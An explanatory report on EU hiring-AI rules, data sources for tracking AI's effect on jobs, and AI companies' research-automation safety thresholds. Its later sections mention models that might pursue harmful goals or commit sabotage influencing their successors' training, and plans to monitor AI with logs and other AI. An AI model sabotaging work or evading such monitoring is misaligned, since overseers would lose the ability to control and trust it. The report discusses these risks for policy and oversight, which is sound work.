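The high-risk duties for hiring software don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed them by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament had approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for systems on the high-risk list, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules.

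The introduction to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as reasons. Most of the standards are still missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one standard, on quality management. The Commission also missed the February 2, 2026 deadline for its guidelines and published the draft on May 19.

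The Commission had proposed to drop the database entry for exempt systems, as part of a package that it estimated would save €297 million to €433 million, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*. The only record of an exempt system would then have been a document in the provider's files. Parliament and the member states kept the entry. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that providers will have to supply less information but must still register.

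### One hiring office, four tools

Suppose a company gets 400 applications for a job, including 20 duplicates. A recruiter used to read them all and choose ten people to interview. Over a few years the hiring office buys four AI tools from different vendors. The table shows how the rules would probably apply once the high-risk duties start, and gives invented figures for what the recruiter still reads.

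| Tool added | AI Act | GDPR Article 22 | Applications read in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 400 |
| Document sorter | Exempt; vendor documents and registers it | Doesn't apply | 400 |
| Duplicate finder | Exempt; vendor documents and registers it | Doesn't apply | 380 |
| Summarizer | Exempt if it only restates facts, high-risk if it evaluates | Probably doesn't apply | 60 |
| Ranking tool | High-risk | Probably applies if nobody looks at low-ranked applicants | 30 |

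The sorter and the duplicate finder are easy cases because the Act's introduction gives both as examples of narrow procedural tasks. The duplicate finder should only flag duplicates, though, because hiding an application it had mistakenly flagged would exclude a candidate.

The summarizer is harder to classify. The European Commission would exempt a tool that shows an unaltered employment history, but it treats any judgment of a candidate's suitability or merit as evaluation. A summary that gives dates and job titles is probably exempt, while one that mentions "limited leadership experience" probably isn't and may also be profiling. Most summaries fall between these two examples because the software has to choose what to leave out. The vendor initially decides whether its product is exempt.

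The ranking tool is clearly high-risk. The Commission's examples include a similar tool, where recruiters can override the ranking but use it as a main input. The vendor has to meet the full set of requirements. The office also has duties under the high-risk rules for the first time, such as assigning competent people to oversee the tool and telling applicants about it. If the recruiter looks only at the top 30, software alone has in effect rejected the other 350, which is the kind of decision Article 22 was written to cover.

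In this example, the recruiter stops reading most applications in full once the summarizer is introduced, one step before the law's heavy duties are certain to apply. Ranking may still be the bigger change, as the law treats it, because it hides 350 of the 380 applicants from the recruiter, who still considers all of them when reading summaries. RAND's proposal addresses this kind of control over which options people see.

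### The case for exempting small tasks

Without Article 6(3), software that schedules interviews, thanks people for applying, or checks a lawyer's membership number against the bar's register could face the same duties as software that ranks candidates. The European Commission exempts the first three. Imposing those duties on them would cost small vendors money, protect hardly anyone, and give inspectors more paperwork to get through before they reached riskier tools.

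Some exempt tools help with oversight. The third condition, for example, covers software that uses anonymized data to look for bias in past hiring decisions. Fewer companies would audit their recruiters if doing so carried the same legal burden as replacing them.

### Can the recruiter still check the ranking?

Both laws rely on people to correct software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that take this approach. Some restrict decisions made without a person, as Article 22 does, some emphasize that officials can overrule the software, and some require officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded from earlier research that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They often defer to the software, and when they do overrule it, they often do so in the wrong cases. He argued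 that the policies can make things worse, because a promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm easier to adopt and leaves a junior official to take the blame.

Green's survey covers government policies and doesn't measure how often recruiters or loan officers approve a recommendation without checking it. Some reviewers also do better than he suggests. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a US child welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. They could compare the score with other information about the family, including what the caller had told them.

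A recruiter in the hiring office who reads full applications can notice that the ranking tool has put a good candidate in 200th place, but one who reads only summaries may miss it, especially if the summarizer leaves out the same things that the ranking tool undervalues. So the summarizer, though harmless when the office bought it, can weaken the human oversight that the law later requires for the ranking tool.

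Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. But the article doesn't require anyone to test how many of a hiring system's bad rankings a recruiter catches. Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that people can oversee it.

### Who has to look at all four tools

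Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats several AI systems as one if they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. Parts that would be exempt on their own then lose the exemption. This also applies to AI agents that act through a chain of linked steps. If the ranking tool used the sorter's folders and the summarizer's text, all three could become parts of a single high-risk system.

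The rule works best against a vendor that splits one product into harmless-looking pieces. In the hiring office, four vendors each assessed their own tool before selling it, and none planned the combination. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* notes that a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or repurposes another system for a listed use, takes on the provider's duties. An office that connected the tools to score applicants might take on those duties. It is much less clear that an office has modified anything if its recruiter opens four programs one after another.

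The GDPR may fill part of the gap. Article 35 requires an organization to assess the impact of data processing that is likely to be high-risk, and to review the assessment when the risk changes. An office could use this assessment to examine all four tools together and count how many rejected applicants had their applications read by a person, but it would have no general duty to publish the result. If the office stopped phoning applicants' former employers without giving the task to software, neither Article 22 nor the AI Act's list would cover the change.

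## Tracking AI at work through usage data and job statistics

European law doesn't clearly require anyone to record that a recruiter has stopped reading applications in full. Anyone looking for such changes across a whole economy has to rely on two kinds of existing data. AI companies sort their users' conversations by task, while statistical offices, payroll firms and economists count jobs.

### How Anthropic counts tasks

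Anthropic has published its Economic Index, probably the best-known task count, every few months since early 2025. Anthropic (2026) explains in its January report, *Economic primitives*, that it samples anonymized conversations and has Claude answer questions about each one, including which O\*NET task the conversation fits. A request to fix a bug, for example, goes under modifying software to correct errors, the most common task in the index.

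Claude also sorts the conversations into five types. Anthropic counts two as automation. In directive conversations, Claude completes the task with little back-and-forth, and in feedback loops, the user sends the result back for changes such as "make it more casual". Anthropic counts the other three as augmentation, where the user works through a task with Claude over several rounds, has Claude check something, or asks for an explanation.

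The labels describe the conversation but not what the person does next. If a loan officer pastes in an application and asks for a decision letter, the conversation counts as directive whether the officer then studies the letter for an hour or sends it unread. The step is automated, in the sense that nobody reviews it, only if the officer sends the letter unread.

### The January and March reports

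These are the index's main figures for the Claude website. The August shares are calculated from the changes that Anthropic reported.

| Data from | Published | Share of the ten most common tasks | Augmented | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Early 2025 | 21% | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | September 2025 | 23% | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | January 2026 | 24% | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | March 2026 | 19% | Slightly higher | – |

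Automation overtook augmentation in August 2025 but fell behind again three months later. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to collaborate more with Claude.

Companies also build Claude into their own software through an interface called the API, where automation is much more common than on the website. In *Learning curves*, the March report, Anthropic (2026) found augmentation rising on both platforms while coding work moved from the website to the API. Work as a whole could still have become more automated. For example, if augmentation rose from 55 to 57 percent on the website and from 25 to 30 percent in the API, but the API's share of all work grew from half to three quarters, the overall share of augmentation would fall from 40 to about 37 percent. Anthropic reports the two platforms separately, so the published shares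 don't show whether overall augmentation rose or fell.

The count also depends on how software divides up work. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, splits a job into many small API calls, and the index labels each call as a separate task. A programmer who moves a project from the website to Claude Code can therefore add several kinds of task to the count without doing anything new.

One measure of AI's spread is the share of jobs that have had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude at some point. This share was 49 percent in the January report and barely changed in the March report, because almost every task in the new sample had appeared before. But the March report also found that website users were giving Claude more freedom to make choices.

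The index is more useful for showing which parts of a job AI is reaching. The January report estimates that travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket purchases and payment collection, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. The estimate assumes that people stop doing the tasks they now do with Claude. For travel agents, this shift would reverse the one after the dot-com years, when they lost bookings and kept planning.

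### Thirteen exchanges or one prompt

The June report was the first to classify what each conversation produced, such as an explanation, a spreadsheet or a blog post. Anthropic also had its classifier rate how much Claude decided on its own, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Translations scored low because the original text largely determines the result. Websites scored high because somebody has to choose the layout, the colors and the wording.

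Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in ordinary chat for 26 of 31 kinds of output. (The chat figures include Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.) The average gap was 0.37 points. About a third of it came from people using Claude Code to make different things. The other two thirds, roughly 0.25 points, came from people delegating more of the same tasks.

Blog posts show the difference most clearly. The median chat that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt from a person. A task count would record one blog post either way, but a writer who goes 13 rounds can reject an example, reorder the argument or drop a claim that sounds wrong. When the writer gives only one prompt, Claude makes most of those choices, and the writer can only accept or change the finished post.

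A better model explains only part of the gap. Opus, a more capable class of Claude models than Sonnet, handled 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but 10 percent of chats. Among conversations that used Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points, so Anthropic thinks the product probably matters more than the model. This suggests that people can hand more work to AI when they change tools, even if the model is no more capable.

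However, the report compared different people using two products at about the same time, and didn't follow anyone who switched between them. People who write blog posts in a coding tool may be unusually practiced at delegating. They may also put an outline, a style guide and all their arguments into that one prompt, which could leave the AI fewer decisions than 13 short messages would. An AI classifier produced the autonomy ratings, so it is hard to know how much 0.37 points matters in practice.

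Asking users may not reveal a problem either. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude, and those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. They also reported learning as much as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that people's skills can erode even while they feel they are learning, and the evidence that the airline pilots overrated their manual flying supports this concern. The respondents aren't typical workers, since about 30 percent had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US employees.

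### Asking workers instead of reading their chats

Chat logs contain no information about people who don't use AI. To include them, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used a US survey designed to be nationally representative, with about 5,000 people in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Asking everyone about thousands of tasks was impossible, so the survey showed each worker the ten most important O\*NET activities for their occupation. Workers ticked the ones they did, then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. For each task, the adoption rate is

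workers who use AI for the task / all workers who do the task

By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues call its use "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used it, but the highest adoption rate for any single task was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. Two people with the same job and the same tasks therefore often differ in whether they use AI, and an average for the occupation does not show this difference.

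Exposure scores also predicted use poorly in the survey, explaining between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in AI adoption across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers tended to use AI less than their scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills.

Bick and colleagues compared their results with task counts from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The four sources differed widely, and no two had a correlation above 0.4. The researchers attribute much of this to classifiers that use the text of a conversation, usually without information about the user's occupation. A lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a paper both appear to be editing. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "editing written materials", though only 2.4 percent of workers have an occupation that lists that task.

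The criticism is convincing if the goal is to learn which occupations use AI. It is weaker against the finding about blog posts, because the number of prompts doesn't depend on the writer's job title.

The survey can miss AI built into other software, which people may not notice they are using. Respondents report whether AI helps with a task, but help can mean anything from fixing commas to making the decision. Almost 80 percent of chief executives said they used AI for work, but the figure doesn't distinguish using it to edit a speech from letting it choose which factory to close.

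A task that passes entirely to AI could even lower the adoption rate. Suppose 100 loan officers approve loans and 40 of them use AI to help, so adoption is 40 percent. The banks that employ those 40 then let software approve loans by itself. If the 40 officers stop ticking approval as one of their tasks, the survey counts only the 60 who approve loans without AI, and adoption drops to zero. The share of workers who do each task would reveal the change, but those shares were very stable across the four rounds, so such transfers probably weren't common.

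### Job totals and the mix of occupations

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026 when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). One month's figures can't show whether AI played a part. Over a longer period, the totals look healthy. In September, the economics writer Noah Smith pointed out in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026) that the share of prime-age Americans with jobs was close to its record, and that software developers were a growing share of the workforce even though they wrote less and less of the code themselves. A count of developers would not show that change in their work, just as counts of bank tellers did not show which tasks cash machines had taken over.

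The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, looks for AI's effects in employment data. Its October 14, 2026 analysis found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. A year earlier, the lab had compared how fast the mix of occupations was changing with how fast it changed when computers and the internet spread. This measure captures only moves between occupations. If 3 workers in 100 leave clerical jobs for nursing, the mix changes by 3 percent, but it stays the same if all 100 keep their titles and hand half their work to AI.

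The dispute over chat logs also affects job studies, because economists must decide which occupations are exposed to AI before comparing them with the rest. Bick and colleagues say that papers from the Budget Lab, Stanford and Anthropic used chat logs to do this, and that the resulting measures are likely to be inaccurate. A study that puts the wrong occupations in the exposed group can easily miss a real effect.

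### Fewer first jobs

Evidence of an effect is stronger for people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software company. After allowing for shocks that hit whole firms, it found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to a comparison group. This doesn't mean that 16 percent of the jobs disappeared. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The relative declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work.

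Recent graduates as a group don't show the same problem. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment from June to August 2026, when they expected any effect to be easiest to see. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed didn't change the conclusion.

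Both findings could be correct. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, and then counts as employed. After telephone exchanges went automatic, young women likewise found other work, some of it worse paid. Anthropic's labor market research fits this explanation, since it found no systematic rise in unemployment in highly exposed occupations but some signs of slower hiring of young people.

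The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, give a larger estimate. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). In industries that use a lot of AI, entry-level positions also made up a slightly smaller share of job postings than usual. But the 1.5 million figure relies on the assumption that the pre-pandemic trend would have continued, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom as possible causes of the shortfall.

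The best evidence that AI reduces hiring may come from Denmark, because researchers there can link each firm's AI use to its payroll. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each one's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11 percent further below trend than at firms without AI. It was 25 percent below trend in exposed occupations and 7 percent below in others. The whole effect came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, at adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, and it was too small to show up in national employment.

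SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites research with a different result, in which firms that bought AI for business use increased employment by 10 percent over two years. Firms that spend heavily on AI may have been growing anyway, which makes the Danish comparison with each firm's earlier path valuable.

A drop in junior jobs matters for oversight even if total employment doesn't fall. A bank that hires no trainee loan officers for ten years may have nobody to replace the senior officers who supervise its software.

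### New York's question about automation

Since March 2025, New York State has used its form for announcing mass layoffs to ask employers whether technological innovation or automation was one of the reasons. No employer said yes in the first months.

That could mean AI was causing few mass layoffs, but it is weak evidence. The employer is the only source, layoffs seldom have a single cause, and a company gains nothing from telling the state that machines replaced its staff. When companies announce layoffs to investors, they are tempted to overstate AI's role. SIEPR reports that economists and industry leaders doubt many companies' claims that AI is behind their layoffs, and that some of these layoffs seem intended to free up cash for AI spending or undo hiring from the pandemic.

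Even if employers answered honestly, layoff notices would cover only people who lose a job. SIEPR says human resources executives see AI's effects less in layoffs than in merged roles and avoided hiring, neither of which requires a notice.

### What 58 companies told Anthropic

Interviews can reveal jobs that a company decides not to create. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. According to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), about two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies were hiring more, mainly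 to introduce the AI tools.

The researchers chose the companies for variety, and all of them were customers of the firm asking the questions, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for the US economy. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that many companies had cut back on contractors, especially abroad, and US job statistics wouldn't include those losses. Hiring has changed at Anthropic too, where Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found that junior positions make up a smaller share of technical hiring than before (*How employment is changing at Anthropic*, 2026).

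One company cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90 percent after introducing an AI agent that checks documents against its approval rules. The software now does checking that people would otherwise have done, but this doesn't appear in layoff notices or as a drop in payroll, because those people were never hired. Of these sources, only the interview records why the company cut its hiring plans.

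Another company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives now query databases themselves with AI's help. Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending those queries. The executives may have gained some control, since they no longer wait for an analyst to tell them what the data show, but they have also lost someone who might have noticed when a query was wrong.

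### Who holds the data

Suppose a bank builds a loan-scoring tool on Claude. Its officers gradually start approving whatever the tool recommends, and the bank stops hiring trainees. The table shows what each source would probably record.

| Source | What it would record | Who holds the underlying data |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Index | More API use for loan tasks | Anthropic |
| Bick and colleagues' survey | Officers who say AI helps them approve loans | The researchers, who publish the adoption rates |
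| Payroll records | Fewer young loan officers | ADP |
| Mix of occupations | Almost nothing | US government |
| Layoff notices | Nothing | New York State |
| Company interviews | The whole change, if someone at the bank mentions it | Anthropic |

None of the first five would show that the officers had stopped deciding. The bank could test for this by planting errors, but it doesn't have to share the results with any of these monitors.

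Anthropic has the most detailed record of how people delegate work, and it also sells the product they use. It decides what to ask about each conversation and what to publish. In June it changed how it samples conversations, which makes comparisons with earlier reports harder. If the bank had built its tool on another company's model, the index would not include it. Outsiders depend on what each company releases. Bick and colleagues had to leave Google's Gemini out of their comparison because its task-level data weren't public.

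Denmark's data don't depend on an AI company's cooperation. The government surveys firms about whether they use AI and records every wage payment in a register. Adding a survey question about which decisions firms let software make without review would be fairly cheap, although the answers would be only as reliable as the managers who gave them.

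## AI companies and the replaced researcher as a warning threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set a threshold for how much of their own research AI can take over before they need stronger safeguards. They single out research because AI that improves AI could bring on every other danger sooner. They are also unusually well placed to notice the change, since they build the AI, employ the people it might replace and keep records of both.

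### Where the companies draw the line

A model's abilities usually grow a little with each version, but a company can't redesign its security every few weeks. So AI companies describe a few dangerous capabilities in advance, specify which safeguards each capability requires, and test new models for them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

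A model could still cross a threshold between two rounds of tests. To guard against this, Anthropic's first policy called for testing every three months, with a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October 2024 that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that margin, because its methods couldn't predict so far ahead with confidence. It saw little risk in this because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly. It also lengthened the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't rush the tests. Both the missing margin and the longer interval would be harder to justify if capabilities jumped.

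The research thresholds use two main units, a human role and the speed of progress. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces the October 2024 wording, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the current version. The table paraphrases the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company and version | What AI would have to do | Unit |
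|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | "Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher" | Role |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | Speed |
| Anthropic, 2026 | "Fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | Role |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Bring about "double the rate of progress" | Speed |
| OpenAI, 2025, lower level | Help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Speed, with a role as the yardstick |
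| OpenAI, 2025, higher level | Outperform human research scientists, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Role or speed |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Role |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Speed |

None of these thresholds is a score on a test. The roles range from one junior employee to a whole research staff.

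Anthropic defines double speed as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, a developer normally uses 3 times as much computing power each year and gets 3 times as much out of each unit of it, a ninefold gain. At double speed, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic would also have to find that progress was twice as fast as any it had seen over at least three generations of models developed without much help from AI, and that AI was plausibly a major cause.

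Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to reach Anthropic's speed threshold, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in one of its *Notes* in July 2026 that coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled the productivity of individual Anthropic researchers. Kwa based this on the company's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Even if Kwa is right, the company could still be below the threshold.

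### One junior researcher

Anthropic originally treated the junior researcher and the dramatic acceleration as two ways of crossing the same threshold. In March 2025 it made them separate thresholds, with the junior researcher as the lower one. If a model reached that lower threshold, the company would have to identify the most immediate ways the model might pursue harmful goals of its own, and explain how it had reduced the danger.

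By early 2026, it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had given a similar warning about Opus 4.5. When it launched that model in November 2025, the company promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any later model that was clearly more capable, and it now published such a report for Opus 4.6.

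The policy's wording made it difficult to judge whether a model had reached the threshold. The policy called for tests on "representative tasks", so somebody had to decide which tasks represent a junior researcher's job. The ability to fix a bug is much easier to test than the ability to notice that a result looks too good or to know when to ask a colleague. The word "fully" also made the threshold very hard to reach, as it did when Frey and Osborne labeled an occupation automatable only if machines could do every task in it. A model that did 95 percent of the work would not have met the threshold, but the company would have had much less reason to hire junior researchers.

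Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 announcement, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Its table of thresholds no longer includes the junior researcher. To meet the new threshold, AI must be able either to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times their cost, or to double the rate of progress.

The rewrite also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits unconditionally to following the industry recommendations. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but the change means that crossing the threshold no longer obliges the company to stop.

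The new policy does address some cases between a capable assistant and a fully automated laboratory. A separate threshold applies when people rely heavily on AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets, and those systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. According to the policy, this will probably matter first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained. The threshold depends partly on what the company lets AI do, so AI could reach it without being able to replace anyone. The policy also says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research.

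### Six agent hours for every human hour

In October 2026, Wilmers and colleagues published a study of how work at Anthropic had changed. The Economic Index uses only conversations, but these researchers could also see who was hired and what people produced. They used employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and scorecards from hiring decisions. They also did 17 in-depth interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

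*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, reports that in August 2026 interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour worked by Anthropic employees. In the research organization, the ratio was 19 to 1. Both ratios exclude agents that run entirely on their own.

A year earlier, the company's staff had described something much closer to assistance. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. They used Claude in 59 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of it. They mostly kept high-level design for themselves, though many expected to keep delegating more as models improved.

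Agent hours are an awkward unit because an agent may do in one hour what would take an engineer a week, or may spend the hour on an experiment nobody needed. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*).

The output figures are better evidence that the work changed. Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) per person as in December 2025. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters began adding far more code, and colleagues didn't delete or reverse the agents' code any more often than code written by people. But the engineers didn't adopt agents at random times. Someone about to start a big project has a good reason to try an agent that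 week and would have written more code anyway.

Since early 2025, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires had fallen from 27 to 9 percent, and the junior share of its technical staff from 21 to 14 percent. But the company had tripled in size in a year. If it had hired 100 technical people in one period and 300 in a later one, it would have hired 27 juniors each time. The study therefore doesn't show that Anthropic dismissed its junior researchers, or even that it hired fewer of them.

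AI probably explains part of the decline in entry-level hiring, judging by what managers said. In January 2026, core technical teams began discussing a lower need for juniors. In an April survey, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. These are the opinions of people whose employer, Anthropic, sells the product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing in the Guardian, which noted that Anthropic might list its shares as early as November.

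Some employees kept their jobs after AI took over their work. One team used to write short text for the company's website, including the greetings users see. In spring 2026, it started leaving this to AI and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. A threshold based on whole roles would not have detected the change, since nobody was replaced.

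### More output than people can read

In interactive sessions at Anthropic, agents spend about 80 percent of the elapsed time waiting for a human reply. If people answered instantly, the same agents could in principle do five times as much in the same period. A company could also shorten the wait by letting agents go ahead without asking, and the theory of chained tasks predicts that firms will do this as AI becomes more reliable.

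Wilmers and colleagues used the average amount of text per session to estimate how long employees would need to read what their agents write. For nontechnical employees, it was half the work week, or about 20 hours of a 40-hour week. That doesn't include time to check the agents' claims or do any other work.

An engineer can run a program without reading every message the agent wrote while building it, much as a manager doesn't read every draft. But people still have to choose what to look at, and they increasingly use software to help. The study calls this "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents' output and building tools that show what agents are doing. Its share of employees' interactive Claude sessions rose from 10 to 22 percent. Anthropic plans something similar for safety. Once AI reaches the research threshold, the company intends to log all critical AI development and have AI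 search the logs for suspicious behavior, including by other AI systems.

Technical employees who manage nobody now spend 16 percent more time in meetings than a year ago. Quiroz-Gutierrez takes this as a sign that people are concentrating on coordination and decisions. That is plausible, and it would mean that researchers still choose the direction of the work. But the study doesn't measure how often they accept an agent's proposal for what to do next, so we can't tell from it whether they choose as much as they used to.

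### The case for watching capability directly

All these figures describe what people do with AI, so they come too late if a new model is suddenly much better than the last. An alternative is to measure the model before anyone uses it, and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a metric for this in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) reported how well successive OpenAI models predict text and argued that companies should use the same metric when they set safety standards.

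A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss measures how surprised it is by the one that actually comes. If *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token, then

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = *e*^loss

If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. At a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better. The loss, also called log-perplexity, matters because a model can't predict a difficult text well without learning something about its subject. For instance, the purpose of a program helps predict its next line.

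OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. These slopes imply that it fell further in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it. The usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training data, would have predicted a slowdown.

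AI companies offer the best case for watching capability jumps, because they can measure a model's loss before any employee uses the model and without having to define what a junior researcher does. If AI is helping to improve AI, the acceleration might show up first in those measurements. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027.

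But the break may have an explanation other than AI doing AI research. A LessWrong user, writing in *gw's Shortform* (2026), thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If so, the results of mostly human work arrived all at once, and the factor of seven looks so large partly because the earlier period was unusually slow. gw doesn't claim to know this, but it fits the flat line before 2026 and should be the first explanation to rule out.

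The measurement also has problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that differences in how models divide text into tokens can change their scores, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact, though the post expresses doubt about this.

Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad capability scale. Tracking only the loss would not have revealed that OpenAI's models were learning to reason through long problems.

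In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. The loss of OpenAI's models on code fell abruptly while two broader capability measures stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers offered a hypothesis in a December note, which is that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. OpenAI's models clearly became much better at predicting code, but it is less clear that their capabilities improved as much.

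### A limit on perplexity

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits before AI becomes far more capable than people. In a November 30 essay, they argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they would let the limits rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before each increase, and the suggested measure is perplexity.

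Suppose the companies agreed not to train models below a certain loss until they could detect, say, 99 percent of deliberate sabotage in tests. A company that reached the limit would have to stop improving its base model until its monitoring met that standard. Unlike a role threshold, this limit wouldn't require anyone to judge whether the model could do a person's job, and it would apply even if the company had never used the model for research.

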